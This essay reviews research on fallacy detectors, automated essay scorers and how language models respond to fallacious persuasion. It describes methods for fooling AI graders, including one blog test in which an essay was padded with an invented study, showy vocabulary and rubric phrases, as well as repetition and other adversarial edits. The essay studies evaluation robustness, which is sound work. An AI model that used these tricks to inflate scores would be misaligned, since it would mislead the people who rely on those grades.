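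It is less certain that the pairing caused this, because the pairs also gave the detector new topics, a new writing style and hundreds of extra valid arguments. A fairer comparison would add the same number of unpaired GPT-4 arguments, but none of the three versions did that. The 300 test arguments aren't paired, so the result is a false alarm rate rather than a pair accuracy.

Singh reviewed the remaining mistakes by hand. The retrained detector still flagged reasonable concerns about who funded a study as personal attacks, sound either/or reasoning as false dilemmas, and well-supported predictions as slippery slopes. The seven fallacies it missed included appeals to pity, tu quoque and post hoc reasoning. The detector seems better at recognising what an argument resembles than at assessing whether the evidence is good enough.

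Singh suggests that people might also disagree about some of the 40 arguments that the detector wrongly flagged. On a sample of 60, human labels agreed with a kappa of 0.77. One disputed argument was that Sally doesn't believe in God, "so she must be an atheist", which is a false dilemma if agnosticism counts as a third option and otherwise true by definition. But a small Llama model with a good prompt wrongly flagged only 14 of the same 150 valid arguments, so it correctly labelled at least 26 of the 40 that the detector got wrong. Ambiguity therefore probably explains only a minority of the false alarms.

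### The same arguments and three prompts

Singh gave the 300 arguments to two Llama models that Meta released in 2024, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and varied the prompt. The simplest version was "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?", with an instruction to answer yes or no. A fuller version had the models label each argument "valid" or "fallacy" and briefly defined both labels. The last version included four labelled examples before the question.

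| Prompt | 8B: fallacies caught | 8B: valid flagged | 70B: fallacies caught | 70B: valid flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with definitions | 98.0% | 9.3% | 98.7% | 18.7% |
| Four examples | 98.7% | 20.7% | 99.3% | 34.0% |
| Plain question | 98.7% | 54.0% | 100% | 74.0% |

The prompt hardly affected how many fallacies the models caught, but it changed the false alarm rate by a factor of four or more. All three prompts would have looked excellent on a test made up only of fallacious arguments. The larger model also wrongly flagged valid arguments more often, whatever the prompt.

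The yes/no wording may have invited a "yes", but it can't be the whole explanation, because preliminary results were about as bad when Singh asked whether the argument was valid or contained a fallacy. Singh thinks the models cautiously flag assertive reasoning unless the prompt tells them otherwise. The undefined term "logical fallacy" may also suggest a strict standard, under which almost any everyday argument has a gap. The examples in the four-example prompt may not have helped much either. In one, the remark that someone's opinion on climate change can't be trusted because he isn't a scientist is labeled a personal attack, though many readers would call it a fair point about expertise.

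Singh presents the retrained detector as the safer choice because it needs no prompt, and users write unpredictable ones. That advantage is limited, because in most products the developer writes the prompt and the user supplies only the argument. The best prompt in the paper was two sentences long, and with it the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right 94.3% of the time, ten points more than the retrained detector. The detector is still smaller and cheaper to run. The paper's abstract also understates how well the plain prompt did, because it reports accuracies of 63% and 72% as F1 scores. The actual F1 scores were 73.0 and 78.1.

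### What else changes inside a pair

Singh calls the 703 pairs minimally different, but two arguments can share nearly all their words and still differ in more than their logic. One fallacious argument in the paper concludes that vitamins "must have cured" someone who recovered soon after starting to take them. Here is an invented pair on the same lines:

> My cough cleared up the day after I began taking vitamins, so they must have cured it.

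> My cough cleared up the day after I began taking vitamins, so they may have helped it.

The two arguments are the same length and share their first 13 words. The second changes "must" to "may" and "cured" to "helped". Both changes weaken the conclusion, which makes the argument more reasonable, but they also make its tone more cautious. A classifier trained on a few hundred such pairs could learn to treat "must" as a sign of a fallacy, and it might then flag the argument that whales are mammals and so must breathe air.

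An editor could keep the conclusion and improve the evidence, perhaps by citing a trial in which patients on vitamins recovered faster than patients on a placebo. That version would be longer and contain words such as "trial" and "placebo", which could become cues for validity. To make a fallacious argument valid, an editor nearly always has to weaken the conclusion or strengthen the evidence, and each repair uses characteristic words. Singh has released the pairs, so anyone can run the surface-only test on them to see how well the wording alone predicts validity.

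### Reasoning or a new set of cues

Researchers have studied training on edited pairs most closely in a simpler task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such training had looked promising in the film review experiment by Kaushik and colleagues, but the improvement was on reviews that people had edited in the same way as the training reviews.

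Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, asked what happens when the test edits are of a different kind. They sorted edited sentence pairs by type and trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more initial training, on one type at a time. Every training set had 1,400 examples. Each cell below gives accuracy on one type of edit:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Negation |
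|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples, no pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on either set of pairs improved performance on the type of edit in that set but reduced it on the other types. A model trained on insertions scored 14 points lower on negation than one trained without any pairs. Training on a broader type of edit, which replaced whole phrases, generalized better to other types.

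Their explanation uses a small mathematical model. Suppose two features of a sentence, A and B, both bear on the right answer, and a third, S, only happens to go along with it in the training data. An edit that flips the answer by changing only A leaves B and S the same for both answers. A classifier trained on such pairs learns to ignore S, as intended, but also learns to ignore B. Joshi and He calculate that, under their assumptions, these incomplete edits do more harm than good unless the edited features carry about 77% of the total signal (measured as the squared length of the vector of average feature values).

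The same thing could happen with arguments. If the unsound version in every pair changes how the researchers chose the patients but not how many they chose, a classifier trained on those pairs learns to check the selection and ignore the sample size. Gaps like this in the 703 pairs might explain why the detector in Singh's experiment still missed some post hoc reasoning after improving a great deal overall, but nobody has tested this.

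Edited pairs can also strengthen the cue they are supposed to remove. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compared training on about 8,300 examples that included edited pairs with training on the same number of ordinary examples. The two training sets gave similar accuracy on sentences from new sources. The set with edited pairs did worse on a test that adds "and false is not true" to a sentence, which inserts a "not" without changing the meaning. Joshi and He found the same, with accuracy on that test falling from 57.5% to 49.6%. Crowd workers who have to turn a true sentence into a contradiction often just negate it, so "not" predicts contradiction even more strongly in the edited data than in the original data.

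The pairs seem to lack variety. Because the two halves of a pair share most of their words, the paired data in Huang and colleagues' experiment contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary data. When Joshi and He added one type of edit at a time while holding the amount of data fixed, accuracy on new material rose with each step. They also found that pairs beat ordinary examples only when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, and that the advantage disappeared with a stronger model. BERT gained half a point from the pairs, but RoBERTa lost nearly four.

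These results make Singh's improvement a little surprising, since DeBERTa is a strong model. One difference is that CoCoLoFa may contain very few valid arguments that look like fallacies, so the pairs could have supplied examples that the ordinary data lacked. In the sentence task, adding more ordinary examples was enough to supply the missing variety.

Strictly minimal edits may even be the wrong choice for training. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used a program to rewrite film reviews more freely and trained a sentiment classifier on the results. On most reviews from new sources, it did better than a classifier trained on the minimal edits that crowd workers had written for Kaushik and colleagues. The classifier trained on minimal edits did better only when the test itself consisted of human edits. Looser rewrites supply more of the varied differences that a training set needs, whereas a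 test needs pairs that differ in one respect. Newer methods use language models to write the edits, which makes it easy to produce many of them but doesn't guarantee variety. *SALAD* (2025) specifies which types of word the model should change, and this could reproduce the narrowness that Joshi and He describe.

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that leaves the classifier unchanged. A second model rewrites each input to change the suspected shortcut, and the classifier's answers for the different versions are combined in a weighted average. The exercise argument, for example, could be scored with and without the word "therefore". The paper's best method performed nearly as well as models retrained on balanced data. However, someone must first identify the shortcut, and averaging out a cue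 does not add reasoning that the classifier never learned.

Huang and colleagues still recommend edited pairs for testing, despite their results on training. Suitable tests for fallacy detectors are starting to appear. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) includes non-fallacious Reddit arguments, each chosen because it resembles a particular fallacy, so a detector can't succeed by flagging every appeal to authority. In *Towards a Benchmark Dataset for Stress-testing Fallacy Detection Models*, Pothong, Reisert and colleagues (2024) built a pilot set of argument pairs that differ only in how fallacious they are. If a retrained detector ranked such pairs correctly, including pairs with faults missing from its training data, that would be much better evidence that it follows the reasoning than if it had only stopped reacting to "therefore".

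## Essay scoring systems given lies and broken reasoning

Automated essay scoring software predicts the mark a human examiner would give. Like the fallacy detectors, most essay scorers learn from human labels, so they can pick up surface cues that go along with high marks. The stakes are higher for essay scorers, though. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) estimated that such systems had scored about 15 million test takers in three years.

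Researchers have added lies to essays, shuffled their sentences and cut off their conclusions to see whether the scores fall. Few of these edits turn a sound argument into an unsound one, so the results are weaker evidence of how scorers judge soundness than they first appear.

### Learning to match human marks

The earliest essay scorers relied on surface features such as word count, vocabulary variety and sentence patterns, according to *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills* (Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues, 2025). Neural networks later learned their own features from the text. Many developers now skip training and give a language model the essay and a marking rubric.

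If students who reason well also write longer essays with richer vocabulary, a trained scorer can predict most marks without checking a fact or following an argument.

The usual measure of success doesn't reveal this. Quadratic weighted kappa compares the machine's marks with a human's and penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

> penalty = (human mark − machine mark)² / (number of possible marks − 1)²

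> kappa = 1 − total penalty / total penalty expected by chance

On a scale from 1 to 6, an error of one mark costs 0.04 and an error of five marks costs 1.

In an invented example, examiners mark 1,000 essays from 1 to 6, with a standard deviation of one mark. Ten of the essays contain a made-up fact, and the examiners take two marks off each of those. A scorer that can't detect lies misses all ten made-up facts but otherwise matches the examiners exactly. Its total penalty is 10 × 4/25 = 1.6. The squared difference between two marks picked at random averages 2, so the penalty expected by chance is 1,000 × 2/25 = 80. The scorer's kappa is therefore still 1 − 1.6/80, or 0.98.

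### Added lies and missing endings

Kabra and colleagues wanted to test what agreement scores don't measure, so they wrote a toolkit that edits essays in 15 ways. It can add false statements, true but irrelevant facts, song lyrics, Wikipedia sentences or lines from political speeches. It can also delete the beginning or end of an essay, shuffle its sentences or introduce grammatical errors. The edits changed up to a quarter of the text.

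They applied the edits to 2,600 answers by high school students from ASAP, a public collection with eight essay questions. Only two of the questions ask for an argument; four test reading comprehension and two ask for a story. The scorers were EASE, an open-source system with hand-picked features, and four neural networks called LSTM-MoT, SkipFlow, Memory-Nets and BERT (named after the language model it uses).

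After the researchers added lies, EASE and Memory-Nets each gave about half of the essays a higher score than before. The results for other edits make this look less damning. Memory-Nets also raised about half of the scores when the researchers deleted text, so its score changes seem to have been more or less random. EASE raised about 80% of scores across all the edits, including 83% when the edit spoiled the grammar, so it raised scores less often for lies than for the edits overall.

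LSTM-MoT looks like the best of the five because it lowered the scores of 91% of essays with added text, 92% with deletions, and 89% with changes to grammar, wording or order. Every edit was meant to make the essay worse, and the toolkit has no control edit that leaves quality unchanged, so LSTM-MoT may be detecting the faults or marking down any text that looks unusual.

The lies came from an online list of false "facts" and had nothing to do with the essays. None of them served as a premise, so adding them did not change the quality of an essay's argument. The added true facts are a rough control for irrelevance. In one example, a sentence about jogging interrupts an essay about gratitude in a family memoir. All five scorers gave essays with true facts somewhat higher scores than essays with lies, but Kabra and colleagues describe the effect of falsehood as marginal.

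They also asked 200 people to score edited essays, with a revealing result:

| Edit | People who lowered the score | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| Added song lyrics | 91.8% | 32.8% |
| Added true facts | 88.6% | 29.2% |
| Added lies | 79.9% | 23.9% |
| Shuffled sentences | 68.6% | 24.2% |

Human raters deducted more marks for irrelevant truths than for irrelevant lies, and they commonly cited relevance and organisation when marking down the lies. They seem to have objected to the interruption rather than the falsehood. A scorer trained on their marks would learn to penalise digressions, which is useful, but it would not learn to prefer true statements to false ones. The raters may have been stricter than ordinary examiners, because some of them saw the original essay and its score before marking the edited one.

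Three of the five scorers gave more than half of the essays a higher score when the researchers cut off the end, which removed the conclusion. EASE, SkipFlow and Memory-Nets also raised more than half of the scores when the researchers changed the grammar, wording or sentence order.

The last edit replaced the whole essay with output from BABEL, a program by the writing researcher Les Perelman that strings rare words into grammatical nonsense. One sample cites "professor of theory of knowledge Oscar Wilde". On one of the two argument questions, the BERT scorer gave these texts an average of 5.6 out of 6, while SkipFlow gave them 2.0. Kabra and colleagues write that almost all the models gave at least 60% of the available range, but their results support this for only three of the five models.

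BABEL text contains no argument, so a high score for it is strong evidence that a scorer can give high scores to text that has none. A scorer that rejects BABEL text may still fail to detect a hasty generalisation in normal prose.

### Changing the language or the order

Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, criticised the toolkit for changing several things at once and tried to edit one property at a time. The properties, taken from the rubrics of major English tests, were correct spelling and grammar, language complexity, and organisation. A language model corrected each essay's errors or rewrote it in fancier or simpler English, while small programs misspelled words, broke grammar or shuffled sentences.

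The essays came from people learning English, including 1,100 test essays from the TOEFL exam. The researchers compared scorers fine-tuned on thousands of marked essays with language models that received only instructions. This table shows some of the average changes on a scale from 1 to 5, with each scorer's agreement with human marks in the last row:

| | BERT (fine-tuned) | DeBERTa (fine-tuned) | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
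|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Words misspelled | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Fancier language | +0.42 | +0.33 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Sentences shuffled within paragraphs | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.24 | −0.15 |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.29 | −0.19 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

The fine-tuned scorers' marks agreed with the examiners' about twice as well as the language models' did, but hardly changed when a program scrambled the whole essay. The language models' marks did fall, but they fell about three times as much for misspelled words as for scrambled sentences. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on a few hundred marked essays brought its agreement with the examiners close to BERT's, and Wang and colleagues report that it remained sensitive to the edits.

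Llama raised scores for fancy language six times as much as it lowered them for scrambling. One rewrite changed a student's wish to "save up and work hard to get money" into an ambition to "accumulate sufficient capital". A higher mark may be fair on an English test, which is supposed to reward vocabulary. It would be a fault in an argument scorer, because the rewrite doesn't improve the student's reasons.

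Six of the eight edits don't change the reasoning. Shuffling comes closer to doing so, but it mainly damages the presentation. All the premises and conclusions are still in the essay, and a patient reader could often put them back in order. Moving "so later start times probably raise attendance" to the front of the school argument doesn't change how well the evidence supports it. A scorer that marks down a shuffled essay detects poor organisation, which is a different ability from detecting poor evidence.

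GPT-4 Turbo's written feedback suggests that even this ability was inconsistent. Three annotators compared its comments on original and edited essays without seeing the essays. They could identify the edit every time when it made the language fancier, but only 20% of the time when it shuffled sentences across the essay.

Wang and colleagues left content out because, they argue, nobody can change an essay's content without also changing its language. That is strictly true, but the change in language can be tiny. Replacing "did not change" with "did the same" was enough to ruin the school argument, and a similar edit to one sentence of a 300-word essay would hardly affect its style.

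### Edits that should not change the score

Much of the recent research tests scorers for invariance, especially to changes in length. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM-based AES*, found that a scorer built on DeBERTa gave higher marks to essays that simply repeated their own text. The average gain was 0.93 marks on a scale from 1 to 6, according to Walsh and Ivan (2026), *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*

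Walsh and Ivan tried the same trick on a newer system. Their scorer uses GPT-5 models to look for particular features in an answer and then a regression, a weighted formula fitted to human ratings, to turn the features into a score from 1 to 5. It marks short answers, averaging 54 words, about how to handle difficult situations with colleagues or classmates. The researchers edited 545 answers and scored them again:

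| Version of the answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Restatement of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase about being respectful added | 3.28 |
| Rewritten for a reader in about third grade | 2.89 |
| Rewritten for a reader in about 13th grade | 3.22 |
| Matched to another question on the same skill | 2.38 |
| Matched to a question on a different skill | 1.69 |

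Repetition now lowered the score. Restating the scenario made the answers 77% longer but didn't change the score. Spelling errors had very little effect until the researchers had corrupted about a third of the characters, which would make the text hard for a person to read. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, but they tested their own product with edits that had fooled earlier ones and published the weaknesses they found.

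The system's most interesting weakness is in judging relevance, since an answer to the wrong question on the same skill kept about two thirds of the marks it had earned above the minimum of 1. Some of those answers may have been general enough to suit both questions. The system may also reward signs of a skill, such as suggesting a group meeting, without fully checking whether the suggestion would solve the problem posed.

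These results show that a well-designed scorer built on a language model can resist padding and fancy vocabulary. None of the edits weakens the reasoning behind an answer's advice, so the scorer could pass every one of these tests and still accept bad reasoning.

Results from one carefully built system also don't necessarily apply to others. In *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found that GPT and Llama models used without special training agreed only weakly with examiners. The models tended to overrate short or underdeveloped essays, the opposite of the old bias towards length. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) describes a test in which three leading systems marked more than 750 undergraduate essays and matched the examiners' degree class only about half the time. The university's researchers say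 that the systems reward "style over substance", but disagreement with examiners alone can't establish that, since it doesn't show which qualities the systems and examiners weighed differently.

### Finding fallacies in students' essays

Peczuh and colleagues directly tested whether a model can assess reasoning in essays. They used PERSUADE, a collection of more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Trained coders rated 500 of the essays on six critical thinking skills, such as avoiding logical fallacies. The ratings have five levels, which depend partly on the balance between fallacies and evidence. An essay with about equal amounts of each gets the middle level.

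The best scorer was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the coders' ratings. On fallacies, it chose the same level as the coders 50% of the time. The coders had put 230 of the 500 essays (46%) at a single level, so always choosing that level would have done almost as well. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.41. The model had therefore learned something about the order of the essays, but it agreed with the coders much less than the first group of coders agreed with each other on a small training batch (0.79).

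For a related skill, evaluating the strength of evidence, Peczuh and colleagues found that the model gave every essay the most common rating. That rating was right 77% of the time, so accuracy misleadingly made the model look far better than it had on fallacies, even though alpha was only 0.23.

Even with marked examples in its prompt, GPT-5 did somewhat worse than the fine-tuned model across all six skills, with an alpha of 0.54 against 0.61. The researchers don't report its results on fallacies separately. Neither model received the coders' guide to types of fallacy, so part of the gap may be due to missing instructions.

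The model overrated an essay about exploring Venus, giving too much weight to the number of citations and missing contradictions in the conclusion. Its most common mistake, though, was rating an essay one level too low. In an essay on the Electoral College, for example, it treated complaints about fairness as fallacies and overlooked solid evidence about how the system works.

The essays are real, which is a strength, but they are not paired, so even a high alpha wouldn't show whether the model had detected the fallacies or only the kind of essay that tends to contain them. The coders also often couldn't check whether a stated fact was true, because they didn't have the source texts that some students had worked from.

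### A reliability test without broken arguments

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) uses PERSUADE essays to test language model judges. The harness, free software released by the research organisation RAND, edits a set of texts and checks how a judge responds. One test, called label flip, rewrites a text so that it clearly breaks the marking rubric but keeps its topic and general structure. A reliable judge should then change its verdict. The other tests mostly check that the verdict stays the same after a change of layout, a paraphrase, or a longer or shorter rewrite.

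The researchers ran label flip on two collections of chatbot answers to dangerous requests but not on the essays. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that a score of 4 out of 6 has no obvious opposite, unlike a verdict of "safe".

The essay tests used ten essays and four judges: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each figure is the rate at which a judge gave exactly the expected mark, averaged across the four judges.

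| Test on the essays | Expected mark given |
|---|---|
| Exact copies | 37.5% |
| Three changes of layout | 35.0%, 40.0% and 52.5% |
| Longer rewrite | 42.5% |
| Shorter rewrite | 47.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% |
| New essays written to earn a given mark | 68.0% |

The essay results only weakly support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes of layout affect judges more than changes of wording. The judges gave the expected mark to only 37.5% of exact copies, so the low figures for layout may have little to do with layout. The figure for paraphrases was 60%, but a paraphrase can't really be easier to mark consistently than an exact copy, so the difference is probably noise from using only ten essays. If one judge is right on four essays out of ten, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from roughly 10% to 70%.

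The judges did better on the new essays, which a language model had written to fit each mark from 1 to 6. They gave exactly the intended mark 58% to 77% of the time and were off by less than half a mark on average. These essays test calibration, meaning whether a judge uses the scale as intended.

Without label flip, none of these tests requires a judge to notice a bad argument. A judge that ignored reasoning could pass the stability tests by giving every version of an essay the same mark. It could do well on calibration if the essays written to earn a 6 were also longer and more fluent than those written to earn a 2. A judge could therefore get a high reliability score on these essays without ever taking a mark off for a fallacy.

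The results on the other collections suggest that the missing test matters. On FORTRESS, a set of requests related to national security, the judges averaged 50% on label flip, the lowest of their eight test results there. They scored between 72.5% and 82.5% on layout changes, so judges can evidently be fairly stable and still miss a change that should reverse their verdict.

Someone could adapt label flip to essays by requiring only that the mark go down, as in CheckList's directional tests, which avoids having to decide what the opposite of a 4 is. The edit would also have to be narrower than the one in the harness, which allows any clear breach of the rubric, so an editor could satisfy it just by ruining the grammar.

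### A made-up Stanford study

Planted errors are common in tests of short factual answers but rare in tests of essays. *Can Large Language Models Differentiate Harmful from Argumentative Essays?* (2026) found that essay scorers and language models often gave harmful essays higher marks than ordinary argumentative ones. This suggests that their scores depend little on what an essay recommends. The comparison doesn't test whether they detect unsound arguments, though, because a harmful proposal can have true premises and a fluent defence.

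An informal experiment on a personal blog comes closer. *I ran over 1,000 API calls to find out how ChatGPT grades* used Claude to rewrite a mediocre school essay to impress a machine. The new version cited an invented 2024 Stanford study by a "Dr. Marcus Robertson", added words such as "ergo" and "vis-à-vis", and repeated phrases from the marking rubric. Four OpenAI models then graded it 20 times each.

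Three of the four models gave the dressed-up version 10 out of 10. The fourth, the reasoning model GPT-5.2, scored it lower but still raised its mark by more than 1.5 points. A stricter rubric increased the reward for cheating from 1.60 points to 3.85, because it cut the honest version's mark from 8.40 to 6.15 while the dressed-up version stayed at 10.

This experiment is weak evidence about how false evidence by itself affects scores. It used a single essay, and grading it 20 times shows how consistent the models are, not whether other essays would give the same result. The author also made all the changes at once, so the fancy words or the borrowed rubric phrases could account for the whole increase. Separating their effects would take at least three more versions of the essay, each with only one of the changes.

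Even then, a model without web access could not tell a plausible invented study from a real one. A better test would use an error that is visible in the essay itself, such as a study of adults cited as proof of what teenagers need.

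## Language models as targets of sound and fallacious persuasion

Another way to test a language model is to argue with it and see whether it changes its answer. These experiments show whether bad reasoning changes a model's answers, but not how the model would grade that reasoning. A reader can give a weak argument a low mark and still accept its conclusion because they already believed it, or admire a strong argument and remain unconvinced because of other evidence against its conclusion.

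### Debates with and without fallacies

Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023), in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, had one language model try to talk another into accepting a claim. Their test, LOGICOM, uses 100 topics from the New York Times debates used to build the warrant task. Each topic has two opposing claims, for example that declawing a cat should be legal or illegal. GPT-3.5 always played the persuader, and either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played the debater it tried to convince. After each round, Google's PaLM model checked whether the debater had accepted the claim, and the researchers stopped any debate that went past ten rounds.

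They ran each claim three times in each of three scenarios. In the first, the persuader argued alone and without deliberate fallacies. In the second, another copy of GPT-3.5 rewrote the persuader's drafts to include fallacies. In the third, the other copy rewrote the drafts to be persuasive but fair, which controls for any advantage of having a helper.

The paper's main result is that fallacious arguments convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often and GPT-4 69% more often, in relative terms, than the arguments of a persuader working alone. On average, GPT-3.5 accepted 37% of claims argued with fallacies and 29% of claims argued without them. GPT-4 accepted 67% and 37%, respectively.

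Those averages imply increases of 28% for GPT-3.5 and 81% for GPT-4, which don't match the published figures. The 37% average for GPT-4 is probably a mistake. The paper gives the same number for claims that GPT-4 accepted in all three repetitions, and the model presumably accepted some others once or twice, which would make the average higher. An average of about 40% would produce the published 69% increase. The published 41% increase for GPT-3.5 has no such obvious explanation.

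Comparing the two helpers is fairer, since both scenarios include rewriting. GPT-4 accepted 28% of claims from the fallacious helper but not from the logical one, and only 0.83% from the logical helper but not from the fallacious one. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 17.66% and 10.5%. The acceptance rate was therefore about 27 percentage points higher with the fallacious helper for GPT-4, but only about seven points higher for GPT-3.5.

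A debater counted as convinced even if it agreed with the persuader's opening without first disagreeing. In the sample debates, the opening states the claim and one reason for it, and the fallacies come later. Across all three scenarios, GPT-4 switched to agreement in only about 20% of the debates that began in disagreement, so many of its acceptances must have come early.

Payandeh and colleagues also released more than 5,000 pairs of logical and fallacious arguments from the debates, and used PaLM to confirm the fallacy labels. The arguments in a pair share a topic, but the researchers don't report trying to match their length or tone. The arguments could also differ in content, because the fallacious helper's instructions listed "False information" among the fallacies it could use.

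One sample debate, on whether the Catholic Church should make Mother Teresa a saint, shows how loose the match can be. The helper labelled its rewrite a personal attack, and the message begins by telling the debater that an AI has a limited understanding of suffering. But most of it argues that dying patients had a right to pain relief and to their own religion. GPT-3.5 repeated those points when it leaned towards agreeing. If the facts are right, they are relevant reasons, so the label doesn't explain what persuaded the model. In another debate, the helper relied mostly on appeals to emotion, which changed the tone as well as the reasoning.

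### From debatable topics to checkable answers

In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) object that topics like these have no right answer. A model that changes its mind about the length of the school day may have fallen for a fallacy or moved from one reasonable opinion to another. The LOGICOM paper calls such a model "erroneously convinced", which assumes that the new opinion is a mistake.

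The opposing claims in LOGICOM suggest that at least some of GPT-4's acceptances were errors. If GPT-4 accepted 67% of 200 claims, it accepted 134 claims on 100 topics, so it must have accepted both sides of at least 34 topics in separate debates. Declawing, for example, can't be both legal and illegal, so accepting both claims is an error whichever one is right. Some of the other claims may oppose each other less directly, and Payandeh and colleagues admit that the moderator sometimes misreported the debater's position. The same calculation shows nothing about the persuader working alone, because a model could accept 40% of the claims without accepting both sides of any topic.

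Shen and colleagues' test, LoFa, avoids the problem by using 1,952 factual questions whose answers can be checked on Wikipedia. For each question, language models wrote arguments for a wrong answer, using ten types of fallacy. This produced 19,492 arguments, each in three instalments. Another model checked that each argument contained the intended fallacy, and in a trial its labels agreed with those of five human experts more than 95% of the time.

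One question is which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The correct answer is oxygen, but the arguments are for silicon. The hasty generalisation uses granite mountains, then lava, then the sand of the Sahara, each taken to represent the whole crust. The equivocation is on the word "abundant", which is redefined to mean standing alone, so that oxygen bound up in rock does not count.

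Each trial has three steps:

1. The model answers the question. If it is wrong, the trial ends, since it has no correct belief to lose.
2. The model sees the false claim with no argument. If it accepts the claim, the trial ends here too.
3. The model sees up to three instalments of the fallacious argument and answers the question again after each one. A wrong answer ends the trial.

The resistance measure, LFR@k, counts only the questions that survive the first two steps:

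> LFR@k = questions not answered wrongly after k instalments / questions that survived steps 1 and 2

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and is not swayed by the bare claim on 60 of them. Of those 60, it has still not given a wrong answer on 54 after one instalment, 48 after two and 45 after three. Its LFR@1 is 54/60, or 90%, its LFR@2 is 80% and its LFR@3 is 75%.

In one trial, GPT-3.5 first said, correctly, that evidence doesn't support teaching to students' "learning styles". It answered "don't know" after each of the first two instalments, which cited invented studies and endorsements, and gave a wrong answer after the third. LFR@2 treats this trial as a success because "don't know" counts as resistance.

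The measure can also give a weak model a high score. Suppose another model answers 80 questions correctly but changes its answer on 60 of them when given the bare claim. If it then keeps its answer on 16 of the remaining 20, its LFR@3 is 80%, higher than the first model's 75%, even though it kept only 16 correct answers and the first model kept 45. Comparing models therefore requires the number of surviving questions as well as the percentage.

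### Resistance by fallacy and model size

These are the LFR@3 scores for six of the ten fallacies, averaged over four sets of questions:

| Fallacy | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 26% | 20% | 29% | 56% | 80% | 87% |
| Straw man | 44% | 45% | 57% | 59% | 78% | 85% |
| Appeal to authority | 59% | 72% | 80% | 40% | 67% | 80% |
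| False dilemma | 57% | 69% | 74% | 68% | 84% | 91% |
| Hasty generalisation | 66% | 79% | 85% | 76% | 88% | 94% |
| Circular reasoning | 77% | 83% | 93% | 75% | 89% | 93% |
| All ten types | 62% | 70% | 77% | 66% | 84% | 89% |

The GPT-4 column and the overall figure for the smallest Llama model come from the results for each question set, because the paper's averages for them contain copying errors.

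Resistance rose with size in the Llama family, from 62% to 77%. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* cites earlier work that similarly found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade. But size hardly helped against equivocation, which worked on even the largest Llama model on about 70% of the questions. GPT-4 resisted more than GPT-3.5 here, whereas in LOGICOM it accepted far more fallacious arguments. Knowing the right answer may give a model protection that it lacks on matters of opinion. All six models are old by current standards.

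Shen and colleagues conclude that models resist flawed reasoning better than distraction and distortion, but the results for individual fallacies fit this only loosely. The largest Llama model resisted personal attacks and red herrings, which are distractions, about 90% of the time each. It did worse on false dilemmas, which the paper classes as flawed reasoning. The paper's tables also put appeals to authority in different groups. The results for equivocation and straw man are clearer than the grouping.

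Asking GPT-4 to think step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 percentage points on one set of questions, but lowered its resistance to appeals to authority by about two points. Such appeals are hard to reject by reasoning alone, because the error is often factual. In one of the silicon arguments, a "Dr. Helena Richter" tells the United Nations that 10,000 samples proved the crust is 62% silicon. Richter and her samples are invented, but if they were real, her statement would be decent evidence.

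Before writing the fallacies, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 invent false facts for the arguments to use. A model may therefore change its answer because it accepted a false premise, rather than because it missed a bad inference. The bare claim in step 2 doesn't control for this, since it contains no invented evidence and appears only once, while the argument is repeated up to three times. DeepSeek-V3's top score also calls for some caution, because a model from the same company invented the facts, which may have made them easier for DeepSeek-V3 to recognise.

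### The missing sound twin

LoFa has no sound arguments to compare with the fallacious ones, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100%. The test can't distinguish a model that recognises bad arguments from one that rejects every argument, and a developer could raise a model's score by training it to ignore corrections.

One remedy is to start with questions that the model gets wrong and show it sound arguments for the right answer. A model that can tell sound arguments from fallacious ones should often switch to the right answer, while one that rarely changes its answers would not. The sound and fallacious arguments would still have different conclusions, so they wouldn't form a strict contrast pair. A model might simply be more likely to accept true conclusions, as people are.

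A closer pair would keep the false conclusion and repair only the reasoning. Here is an invented example:

> A survey of one mountain range found more silicon than oxygen, so silicon is probably the most abundant element in the crust.

> A survey of every rock type found more silicon than oxygen, so silicon is probably the most abundant element in the crust.

Both surveys are fictitious, so the arguments have false premises and neither is sound in the sense used here. But the evidence in the second would support its conclusion if it were real, so the pair would isolate the effect of the inference. If both arguments persuaded a model equally often, the hasty generalisation would not explain why.

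### Persuasive phrases on wrong solutions

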